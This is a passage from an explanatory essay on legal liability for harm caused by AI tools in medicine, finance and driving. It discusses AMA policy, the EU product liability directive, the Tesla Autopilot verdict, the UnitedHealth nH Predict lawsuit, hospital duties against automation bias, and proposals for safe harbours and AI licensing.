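However, the developer normally writes the statement of intended use. A cautious developer could state that a doctor must independently confirm every result. A radiologist who relied on a clear result would then not have used the tool as intended, and would lose the protection in the situation for which the AMA wants it. Legislators could prevent this by making the protection depend on how a reasonable developer would expect doctors to use the product in practice.

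The policy also covers doctors who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, which is the half of the double bind that mock jurors punished most severely. Of the proposals, this one would harm patients most if legislators drafted it broadly. If a tool correctly flags a tumour and the radiologist dismisses the flag without looking at the film again, the patient has no claim against the developer, because the tool has no defect. Full immunity for the radiologist would then leave the patient with nobody to sue. Under a narrower rule, declining the advice would not in itself be evidence of negligence. This would protect doctors who had a reason to decline, while patients could still sue those who did not look again.

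When an organisation requires doctors to use a particular product that then causes a harmful error, the AMA wants the hospital, health system, insurer or technology vendor concerned to be responsible. This part of the policy is easy to defend, since a doctor who must use a tool did not choose its risks. It also shifts some liability from the developer to whoever made the tool compulsory.

Finally, the association wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Compulsory insurance would help address Phillips's concern that a developer might be insolvent. Disclosure would give doctors the error rates they need to judge a flag. Knowing such rates also seemed to make mock jurors more lenient.

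But disclosure can also protect the developer. If a company states truthfully that its tool finds 95 of every 100 tumours, patients whose tumours it misses will struggle to show it is defective. If the AMA's policy also protected the doctors who relied on the tool, those patients might recover nothing. The AMA's proposals deal better with bad tools than with the ordinary errors of good ones, which may eventually account for most of the harm.

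### Obstacles in American law

I. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 he was surprised by how much responsibility the state medical boards' guidance placed on doctors. He thought developers and hospitals that introduce AI poorly should bear some liability, but acknowledged "some obstacles" to claims against developers.

Under the "learned intermediary" rule, the maker of a drug or medical device generally satisfies its duty to warn by warning the doctor. A developer can use this rule to argue that the doctor, knowing the tool's limits, should have protected the patient. Federal law also blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review, though most AI devices reach the market by an easier route that gives their makers less protection.

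Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, is more optimistic. He told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. The Alabama heart-screening decision only partly fits this pattern, because the negligence claim against the software company failed. KFF reports that some Democrats in the Congress that starts in January 2027 intend to clarify when technology companies are liable for harmful AI outputs. Hospitals generally support requiring developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, according to Bettelheim. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes extra monitoring after sale unless it reflects a product's actual risk.

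### Whether software is a product in English law

Medical Protection's main proposal is to bring AI systems within the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", which is hard to apply to software that a hospital buys separately from a machine.

Lawyers disagree about how firmly the present law excludes software. According to Phillips, Medical Protection bases its case on the view that courts have held software not to be a product under the Act. Phillips herself thinks the law is not entirely settled. The consultation draft of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement distinguished built-in from standalone AI in much the same way as Clyde & Co. The final version could not remove the doubt, because the Taskforce has no power to extend an Act of Parliament.

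Even if Parliament extended the Act to all software, a developer would have a defence where scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow a producer to discover the defect. In the missed-tumour case, the developer might argue that nobody could have predicted this particular error. That argument would be weak if ordinary testing on films of similar tumours would have revealed the error.

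Phillips doubts that manufacturers should be strictly liable. Negligence law lets a court examine everyone involved, so it could hold a hospital liable for deploying a tool irresponsibly and the manufacturer liable for exaggerating how well it worked. She admits that the drawback of this flexibility is that nobody can yet be sure what care the courts will expect. Some guidance may come from outside the courts. In response to Medical Protection's paper, Britain's health department promised to review its recommendations and said that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, was preparing guidance on liability for AI.

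### The European Union's new directive

The EU has already made the change that Medical Protection wants. Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) points out that a drug or device company can also be liable as a manufacturer if it builds AI into an app or a patient support programme.

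A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. Expected use could matter for automation bias, because a developer that sells a tool to save radiologists time should expect them to spend less time on films that the tool has passed. It is unclear whether a court would call a tool defective because its design encouraged radiologists to trust it too much.

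The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If the patient in the missed-tumour case lived in an EU country that had adopted the new rules, and the tool was recent enough for them to apply, he would first have to present enough evidence to make his claim plausible. The later reading of his X-ray might do that. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results on similar tumours, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the tool was defective. It would also presume this if the patient showed that the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that it had obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

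Even with the documents, the claimant might be unable to explain what happened inside the software. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, but only once he has shown that the defect or link he wants presumed is likely. Htin's summary of the directive leaves out this condition, which makes the rule sound more favourable to claimants than it is. The developer can always try to rebut the presumption.

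Under other provisions, a developer cannot reduce its liability to the patient by showing that a doctor's mistake also contributed to the harm, although it may seek a contribution from the doctor or hospital afterwards. Nor can it exclude that liability by contract. It also remains responsible for defects that arise after sale from matters within its control, including its updates and its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

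The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to property and the loss of some data, but not purely financial loss. It therefore strengthens claims in medicine and road transport, but does not help a borrower whom a bank's software wrongly rejects, or a client who loses money because a lawyer relied on invented cases.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive published by the European Commission in September 2022, could have helped some of those people by making fault-based claims easier to prove against both developers and organisations using AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.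 People with financial losses must still rely on each country's ordinary law.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the product liability directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. If a state misses the deadline, its patients generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company until their legislature acts. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A diagnostic tool that a hospital installed in 2025 stays under the old rules, at least until an update changes it substantially. The reform will therefore take years to reach much of the software already in use.

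### How a Florida jury divided the blame

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, jurors had to compare the fault of a careless user with that of the maker of the system he was using. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steered the car and could control its speed, but it required a driver to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at around 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

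Tesla blamed McGee alone. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of his speed, and he admitted that he had not been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in the way.

In August 2025 the federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal, so the award may still change.

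The jurors held McGee mostly responsible for not watching the road but still found that Tesla had contributed. A human's duty to supervise a system therefore does not necessarily excuse the company that built it. But this was one jury, considering a consumer product and a great deal of evidence about how Tesla had marketed it. A developer that sells a tool to trained radiologists and prints the tool's error rates in the manual would have a better defence.

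Legal systems also differ in how they turn such percentages into damages. Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own share of compensatory damages, so the victims could not collect McGee's 67% from Tesla. Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer whose defective product caused the injury would owe the victims full compensation and would then have to recover what it could from the driver. If a doctor or driver cannot pay, the developer bears the loss under the EU approach, while the injured person bears it in Florida.

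### What developers cannot see

Developers reply that they have less control than their critics suppose. A hospital may use a tool on patients it was never meant for, feed it poor data or connect it badly to other systems. In the Alabama case, the widow's own expert thought the clinic had used the programme on an unsuitable patient. A developer may not learn about such a decision until somebody sues.

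Software that works well in one hospital can also do worse in another. Cognizant gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study using records from the University of Michigan's hospital found that the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis and performed considerably worse than its developer had reported. The program had not gone through FDA clearance, so each hospital's own governance was the only check on it.

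Both sides can use this result. Hospitals bought the software partly because of the developer's figures, which is a reason to hold the developer to them. But only a test on a hospital's own records revealed the problem, and the developer could not have run that test without the hospital's cooperation. Htin accepts that failures may remain hidden by confidentiality agreements or in logs that only the user holds, and proposes that deploying organisations report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Once a fault appeared there, developers could no longer claim ignorance of it. This seems fair, since a developer would be liable for faults that it knew about or could have found, and hospitals would have to supply the information.

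### Prices and useful tools

Developers also object that liability could make good tools more expensive or keep them off the market. Suppose a tool reads a million scans a year. It finds 100 tumours that radiologists would have missed, but its false reassurance causes them to miss 20 that they would otherwise have found. If the developer must pay £500,000 for each of the 20, it has to charge another £10 a scan. The developer receives nothing from the 100 patients who benefited. If hospitals refuse to pay the extra £10 and stop using the tool, radiologists will miss 80 more tumours a year.

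Supporters of developer liability can reply that without it, the 20 patients or their doctors' insurers would pay the cost that the £10 covers. Liability is also supposed to give developers an incentive to reduce errors, and a developer that cut the 20 errors to ten could halve the charge. This reply works if hospitals recognise the tool's benefits and can afford its full price. It works less well for a public hospital with a fixed budget, which may notice the higher price more readily than the extra tumours the tool would help it find.

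Liability has driven useful medical products off the market before. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led some American manufacturers to stop making it. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation scheme, financed by a tax on each dose, that took most claims out of the ordinary courts. The vaccine manufacturers faced many lawsuits, whereas medical AI has so far produced very few, so it is hard to estimate how liability will affect AI developers. Htin worries especially about open-source developers, who give their software away and cannot recover the cost of claims through its price. The EU's exemption for non-commercial software deals with much of this problem. Some legislators have gone further and offered developers statutory protection if they meet set standards.

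Liability could also lead developers to change their tools in ways that protect themselves more than patients. A missed tumour can lead to a large claim against the developer, while a false alarm usually leads only to another test. A developer worried about lawsuits could therefore lower the threshold at which its tool flags an abnormality. The tool would miss fewer tumours, but radiologists would see many more false alarms and would have to dismiss most of them correctly.

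## The view that the organisation deploying the AI should answer

Supporters of this third view think the deploying organisation should compensate the patient because it controls how people and software work together. The hospital chose the tool, and it decides whether radiologists see its result before or after they look at the film themselves. The hospital also decides how many films radiologists must read in a day, which partly determines how well they deal with false alarms.

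### Workload, defaults and testing

Suppose a radiologist reads 60 chest X-rays in a three-hour session, or one every three minutes. The hospital buys an AI tool to save time and raises her list to 90, leaving two minutes for each. The tool may be as accurate as the developer promised, and the radiologist as careful as anyone could be in two minutes. If she misses a tumour that she would have found with another minute, the most important decision was the hospital's choice to lengthen her list. The hospital also benefits from that choice, since it gets 50% more X-rays read for the same salary.

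A hospital can also test the tool on its own past films, because it knows which of those patients turned out to have cancer. Once the tool is in use, the hospital can count how often each radiologist disagrees with it. A radiologist who has accepted 2,000 results in a row may not notice the habit, and the developer may never see the record.

Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, adds two practical reasons. A victim can usually identify the enterprise more easily than the individual who worked with the AI, and the enterprise usually has more money. The patient in the missed-tumour case knows which hospital took his X-ray but may not know who read it.

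English law already makes a hospital pay for its radiologist's negligence. This view would also make the hospital liable for arranging the work badly, even if the radiologist was not negligent. The difference matters most if automation bias is common. A radiologist who makes a mistake that most competent colleagues would also have made is probably not negligent, but the hospital could perhaps have arranged the work so that fewer radiologists made it.

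### What a careful organisation has to do

Mayrhofer, a legal scholar in Munich, tries to work out what such a duty would require. She writes mainly about German law, which holds an employer liable for harm caused by its staff only if the employer was also at fault, but presumes that fault until the employer disproves it. An employer must select, instruct and supervise its staff carefully, and must take similar care over technical equipment. Mayrhofer argues that an employer that has a person and an AI system work together must also coordinate them.

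Germany's Federal Court of Justice limits such duties to measures that are "possible" and "reasonable". A measure is possible if the established knowledge of specialists offers a solution that works in practice. Whether it is reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including the size of the risk and the economic effects of the measure. The court has applied this test mainly to manufacturers, but Mayrhofer sees no reason to confine it to them.

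Mayrhofer then uses behavioural research to decide what is possible. Written rules seldom settle how an organisation should divide work between a person and a machine. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively but leaves room for argument about what that means. Courts will have to fill the gap, and Mayrhofer thinks the scientific knowledge they consult should include experiments on how people use AI advice. An organisation could then be negligent for ignoring a cheap precaution that researchers had shown to reduce errors.

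She derives several measures against over-reliance. The organisation can make staff write down their own assessment before they see the AI's advice, and give them advice from more than one AI system. It can train them in how people and AI systems reach decisions, so that when their opinion conflicts with the AI's, they re-examine both. It can also explain why the task matters and what it expects of them.

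The opposite problem is under-reliance, or "algorithm aversion", in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine, especially after they have seen the machine make a mistake. To counter this, Mayrhofer suggests telling staff how well the system performs and, where a comparison is possible, how well people do the same task. The organisation can also make sure staff understand how the system reaches its results. This only works if the system is not a complete black box and the explanation makes sense to people without technical training.

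A hospital could make radiologists trust the software more by passing off its advice as a colleague's or by concealing its past mistakes. Mayrhofer points out that a measure must be legally possible as well as effective, and that transparency rules may forbid such deception.

The evidence behind her list is uneven. The recommendation to record an initial assessment is based on a study of physicians making diagnoses, which is close to hospital work. But the suggestion to use a second AI system is based on an experiment in which people matched items by length, and part of the case for explanations comes from an experiment on choosing jokes. A judge might reasonably hesitate to call these results established knowledge about radiology.

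Even a possible measure is not always reasonable. Mayrhofer uses the Learned Hand formula, which Htin applied to developers, to suggest where the duty stops:

- **The burden of the measure.** The same precaution is harder for a small or new enterprise than for a large, experienced one, so courts can demand more of wealthy market leaders.
- **The probability of harm.** Human checking helps most when the person and the AI system judge cases differently. Suppose a tool misses ten tumours in every 100. If radiologists reading alone would find eight of the ten, making them read first could save up to eight patients from a missed diagnosis. If they would find only one, the same rule would take as much time but help one patient at most.
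- **The size of the harm.** A mistranslated Christmas card does much less damage than a mistranslated instruction for using a drug, so it justifies less checking.

A measure can also create a new risk. Experience with a tool helps staff understand its weaknesses, but they may stop checking it if it usually works, or start rejecting its good advice after seeing it fail. Mayrhofer accepts that research will not settle all such trade-offs for the courts.

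A patient would still have to prove that the hospital had failed in its duty, without knowing how the software worked or how the hospital had organised its staff. The EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive might not have helped, because a recital suggested that it did not cover harm from a human decision that merely took AI advice into account. The Commission reasoned that the victim could trace such harm to a human act. Mayrhofer replies that the human's influence may be illusory. Even if the patient can identify a human act, it is hard to prove that somebody breached a duty of care and that meeting it would have prevented the harm.

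### Firms and senior managers in finance and audit

Financial regulation already places much of the responsibility on the deploying organisation. In an older article on AI in financial services, Pinsent Masons advise firms to prepare to take responsibility for problems with AI systems even when the firms are not at fault, because they are ultimately accountable to the regulator. Customers can complain to the bank or insurer they dealt with, whoever supplied the software. In Britain they can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to compensate them.

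Britain also holds individual executives to account. Under the senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in a manager's area, the Financial Conduct Authority can discipline that manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. This resembles the duty Mayrhofer describes, but it applies to a named person with authority over budgets, staffing and suppliers.

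A failure at TSB, a British bank, shows how the regime can apply to bought-in technology. In 2018 the bank relied heavily on a supplier from its parent group to move its customers to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its outsourcing properly. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who buys a credit-scoring model without adequate checks could face a similar complaint.

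A British company usually appoints a firm as its auditor, and a partner signs the audit report in their own name on the firm's behalf. Under the Companies Act 2006, signing does not in itself add to the partner's civil liability, so a company that loses money through a careless audit will normally sue the firm. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, requires firms to have a quality management system that covers their technology.

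These arrangements show that a professional can remain answerable to a regulator while an organisation pays for the harm. They do not ensure that the organisation tests its tools well. In 2025 the FRC found that the largest audit firms were not formally measuring how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

### When an employer demands deference

Some employees follow software even when they can see that its output is wrong, because their employer requires it and they expect to be disciplined if they don't. They are following company policy rather than showing automation bias, so training them to be more sceptical would achieve little, and making them personally liable would punish them for obeying. The AMA's proposal on mandated tools would place responsibility on the organisation in such cases.

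The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool is about an alleged policy of this kind. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the public health insurance that mainly covers older Americans. The tool estimates how many days of care a patient will need after a serious illness or injury by comparing the patient with similar people in a database of about six million. UnitedHealth cannot easily blame an outside developer, because its subsidiary naviHealth built the tool.

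The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and made employees follow its "rigid criteria" under threat of dismissal. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less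 than five hours, which would leave almost no room for judgment. The ruling records that UnitedHealth denies any use of nH Predict, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

The plaintiffs claim that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, which many reports misleadingly describe as a 90% error rate for the tool. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with nobody re-examining the other 99,800. Patients with good cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be much lower. But such a high reversal rate should have prompted the company to check a sample of the denials that weren't appealed.

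In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let part of the case continue. Medicare patients must normally complete four stages of appeal before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. The judge waived the requirement because the plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the final stage. He had to assume at this point that the allegations were true.

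He dismissed five of the seven claims, however, because federal Medicare law displaces state law on how insurers decide coverage. One of the five was for insurance bad faith, which would have required the court to judge whether using nH Predict was reasonable. The other two, for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith, survived because the court only has to decide whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that its clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

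The case may therefore never resolve whether an insurer is allowed to make its staff follow an algorithm. Another insurer could try to avoid a similar claim by removing the promise from its documents. Federal rules would still require it to consider the patient's medical history, clinical notes and doctor's recommendations, but patients might struggle to enforce those rules by suing for damages.

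In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose documents about how nH Predict works and whether its purpose was to replace doctors' decisions. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the court refused two of the seven requests, including one about employee incentives for using the tool, which matters for the alleged targets. But Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, counts six requests as granted at least in part.

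The parties now disagree about damages. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their plans because they did not receive the human review they had been promised. This theory could cover members who never had a claim denied, depending on how the court defines the class. UnitedHealth wants to rely on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would effectively change a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had raised the defence too late, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed the defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose expert evidence. As of autumn 2026 the court had not certified a class, so the case did not yet cover all affected members.

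Humana faces a similar lawsuit over the same tool. In a separate case, plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx allowed Cigna's doctors to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna is contesting the case. If the allegation is true, a doctor formally made each decision but had no time to consider it, and the insurer designed the process that way.

### Contracts that return the loss to the buyer

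Contracts often make it difficult for an organisation that compensates a patient to recover the money from the vendor whose software failed. A vendor can promise that the software will work as described in its manual without promising that any particular output will be right. It can require the buyer to have a professional check every result, and then blame the buyer if nobody did. It can also cap what it will pay, often at about a year's fees. If a hospital pays £60,000 a year for a tool and owes an injured patient £500,000, this cap would leave the hospital to bear at least £440,000 of the loss, even if the vendor had tested the tool carelessly. The indemnities that the AMA opposes protect vendors even more.

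Pinsent Masons describe another common limit, where a vendor guarantees its algorithm but not the system's outputs once the system has learned from the customer's data. This is reasonable, because the vendor cannot test in advance what the system will learn from data it has not seen. But the customer usually cannot inspect the original training, so each side can blame a failure on the part the other controlled.

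Contract clauses that limit the vendor's liability can be fair. A hospital that gives radiologists too little time should not be able to pass the resulting claims to the vendor, and when two large companies negotiate the terms, the price can reflect who carries the risk. But these clauses still weaken the vendor's incentive to fix faults that only it can fix.

Hospitals and the leading AI laboratories are now arguing over these terms for AI agents, which can carry out tasks with less supervision. At a Newsweek conference in New York in October 2026, Brian Anderson described a "standoff" that is also about who will control the agents. Tanner reports Anderson's view that hospitals are deeply concerned about using agents for high-risk work. They particularly fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. Anderson added that Utah was considering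 shared liability.

The argument for making hospitals liable depends heavily on control. A hospital that can set an agent's permissions, read its logs and switch it off has a good deal of control. If the AI laboratory can change the model without notice and the hospital cannot see why the agent acted, the hospital has less control and a better claim to share the loss with the laboratory.

### Small clinics and firms

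Organisational liability is easiest to justify for a large hospital or bank. A two-doctor clinic has no data scientists, accepts the vendor's standard terms and may have too few cases to learn much from testing a tool. Suppose it takes 2,000 chest X-rays a year and ten show tumours. A good tool that misses 10% of tumours would miss one of the ten on average, and a poor tool that misses 30% would miss three. But the poor tool would have about a 15% chance of missing no more than one, so the clinic could easily mistake it for the good one. A hospital group with 1,000 tumours on file could easily tell the tools apart, because it would expect about 100 misses from one and 300 from the other.

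Mayrhofer's approach takes some account of this, because precautions are a heavier burden for a small enterprise. Courts would not excuse a clinic's individual failings, but they could hold small clinics as a group to a lower standard than teaching hospitals. That is fair to the clinic but less fair to its patients, who would have a weaker claim for the same missed tumour because they had their X-ray at a small clinic.

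A small clinic can still take some precautions. Its doctors can write down a first impression before opening the software's report. The clinic can also ask the vendor for test results on patients like its own, and refuse to buy a tool if the vendor has none. A regulator, a professional body or a group of clinics could run a shared trial to do the testing that a small clinic cannot, and publish the results. Until one of them does, the case for holding the developer liable is stronger when its customers are small, since it sold the tool knowing that they could not check it.

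Bargaining power is harder to share. In English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 allows a court to disregard some unreasonable liability exclusions and caps in a vendor's standard terms, taking into account the parties' relative bargaining strength. A clinic would have to go to court to benefit, possibly against a much richer company, and the Act may not help if another country's law governs the contract. Clinics that buy as a group could negotiate better terms before anything goes wrong.

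## Whether AI should only have to meet the standards of its sector

A small clinic that cannot test an AI tool has to trust that someone else has tested it against a suitable standard. The obvious choice is a sector standard, a rule of conduct, competence or product safety that a sector's regulator or profession already applies, whether or not anyone uses AI. Many companies argue that AI should only have to meet these standards.

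The claim that AI should only have to meet the standards of its sector can mean three things. The first is that existing standards are demanding enough, so legislators need not write extra ones for AI. The second is that anyone who meets the standards should not be liable if something still goes wrong. The third is that nobody should use AI for a task until it meets the standard a person would have to meet.

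The rules for human drivers show that these claims are separate. People must pass a test before they may drive, and the test is much the same for everyone. But a driver who injures a pedestrian cannot avoid liability by showing a licence. A person can therefore accept the first and third claims about AI and reject the second.

### One standard for people and machines

The case for the first claim is that a rule about outcomes should not depend on who or what makes the decision. If a bank refuses a borrower because of her race, she suffers the same wrong whether a clerk or a credit model made the decision. Some sector rules already work this way. American lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, whatever method they used to make it. A lender will struggle to comply if nobody can find out why its model rejected an applicant.

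Extra duties for AI can also delay a tool that is safer than current practice. Suppose radiologists in one country miss 10% of the 5,000 lung tumours visible on chest X-rays each year, and an AI tool would reduce this to 6%. They would miss 300 tumours instead of 500, so a special duty that delays the tool by a year would deny 200 patients an earlier diagnosis. The delay may still be worthwhile, because extra checks sometimes reveal that a tool performs much worse than its developer promised, as happened with the Epic Sepsis Model. But regulators should also count those 200 patients, whom they will overlook if they consider only the tool's errors.

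AdvaMed, the American device makers' association, takes roughly this position. In February 2026 it told the federal health department that the FDA's existing rules for before and after sale already give patients and clinicians trustworthy devices (AdvaMed, 2026). The FDA had authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices by December 2025. AdvaMed also wants the FDA to remain the only federal regulator of these devices, and prefers consensus standards to new third-party evaluation schemes. In comments on an earlier FDA consultation, reported by MedTech Dive, it argued that duplicate monitoring duties could harm both patient safety and innovation. According to Bettelheim, by November 2026 it was urging the FDA to keep its current approach even for generative AI.

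AdvaMed has an interest in this, since its members would pay for any extra duties. The number of authorisations shows how many devices passed the FDA's review, but not how well they have worked since. However, AdvaMed accepts that deep learning, in which a model learns complex patterns from large amounts of data, may justify closer attention than simpler methods, and it criticised draft guidance from January 2025 for treating all AI-enabled devices alike. It also values the "predetermined change control plan", which Congress authorised in 2022. Under such a plan, the FDA approves specified future changes in advance, so the developer can update its software without a new application each time.

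AdvaMed's position is therefore closer to the view that the existing regulator should set the rules according to risk than to the view that AI needs no rules of its own. The first view is easier to defend, but it leaves open how strict those rules should be.

### Compliance as a shield

A safe harbour is a rule that shields a party from liability if it has met stated conditions. Federal law gives similar protection to makers of medical devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a doctor had inflated a balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's artery beyond the pressure stated on its label, and it burst. The catheter had passed premarket approval, and a federal statute stops states from imposing requirements on devices that differ from the FDA's or add to them. The Supreme Court held that the statute pre-empted Riegel's claims,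 because a jury's verdict against the design would in effect impose such a requirement.

Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion contains probably the best argument for safe harbours. A regulator can weigh a device's benefits to all patients against its risks, whereas a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device helped. Developers also find it easier to insure a product, and to decide whether to sell it, if they know in advance what the law requires.

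Most medical AI takes the easier 510(k) route to market, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker that had reached the market this way. The Court reasoned that the FDA had reviewed the pacemaker for equivalence rather than safety. It noted that the agency spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval.

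More than 96% of AI-enabled devices come through the 510(k) route, according to an American Hospital Association figure in 24x7 Magazine. If that share applies to the 1,300 devices AdvaMed cites, about 50 took another route. Some of those used De Novo review, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. Its effect on lawsuits is less settled. Even when pre-emption applies, a patient can sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements and state law provides a matching claim.

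The link between review and protection makes sense, because a developer should have to show more before patients lose the right to sue. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025 takes a different approach. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect an AI developer from civil liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error. The developer would have to meet several conditions:

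- It must publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model and what the model is for, and the main instructions that govern the model's behaviour. It may withhold trade secrets that do not affect safety.
- It must give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways in which it fails and the work it is suitable for.
- It must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure.

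The protection would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, or products that consumers use without a professional. Professionals would remain liable under ordinary law. The bill went to a Senate committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

These conditions require only disclosure, so a developer could qualify with a mediocre tool if it described the tool's faults honestly. Disclosure might be enough if professionals read the documents and adjusted their checking. But in the missed-tumour case, a warning that the tool often missed tumours near the root of the lung would have helped the patient only if the radiologist had remembered it and looked there again after the tool gave an all-clear. If the radiologist did not, but a court found the reliance reasonable, neither the radiologist nor the developer would pay. The patient could recover damages only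 if he had a claim against the hospital.

### Compliance as a minimum

Negligence law usually treats an industry's standards as a minimum. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews did not hear the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. American courts also generally treat compliance with safety regulations as evidence of care, not proof of it. Under the EU's new product liability directive, breaking a safety rule can count against a developer, but following the rules does not prove that its product is safe.

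A regulator writes a standard in advance for a whole class of products, while a developer keeps learning about its own product. Suppose that a year after clearance, hospitals report that a tool misses most tumours behind the heart. The tool still has its clearance, but a careful developer would warn its customers and correct the fault. A complete safe harbour for developers that meet the standard would remove much of the legal pressure to do so. The RISE Act's 30-day rule deals with part of this problem, because a developer that kept quiet would lose its protection, but the rule requires only an updated warning.

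Safe harbours can also lose political support. From the mid-1990s Michigan blocked most product liability claims over FDA-approved drugs, but the state's legislators voted to repeal the law in 2023.

### A licence before practice

The third claim is the most cautious, although people often make it together with the other two. It relies on a comparison with professional licensing. A new doctor must first pass examinations and work under supervision, and cannot skip these steps by promising to compensate injured patients. Damages come after the injury and cannot bring back a patient who dies, so there is a strong case for testing a machine before it takes over a dangerous task.

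Some health policy researchers would apply much of this system to AI. Patel and Blumenthal, whose proposal appears in RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI*, argue that nobody can test every conversation a generative tool might have before it goes on sale. They suggest overseeing clinical tools in a way that resembles the preparation, evaluation and lifelong supervision of human clinicians, without copying medical certification exactly.

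Bressman, Shachar and their co-authors go further in JAMA Internal Medicine and ask whether AI should have a licence. Under their model, which Medical Dialogues summarises, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable while the AI performs restricted or high-risk functions. Once the AI has some autonomy over lower-risk functions, the developer takes on liability, including for malpractice. This matches liability to formal control, but it relies on human supervision for the most dangerous work, where failing to notice the AI's error would do the most harm.

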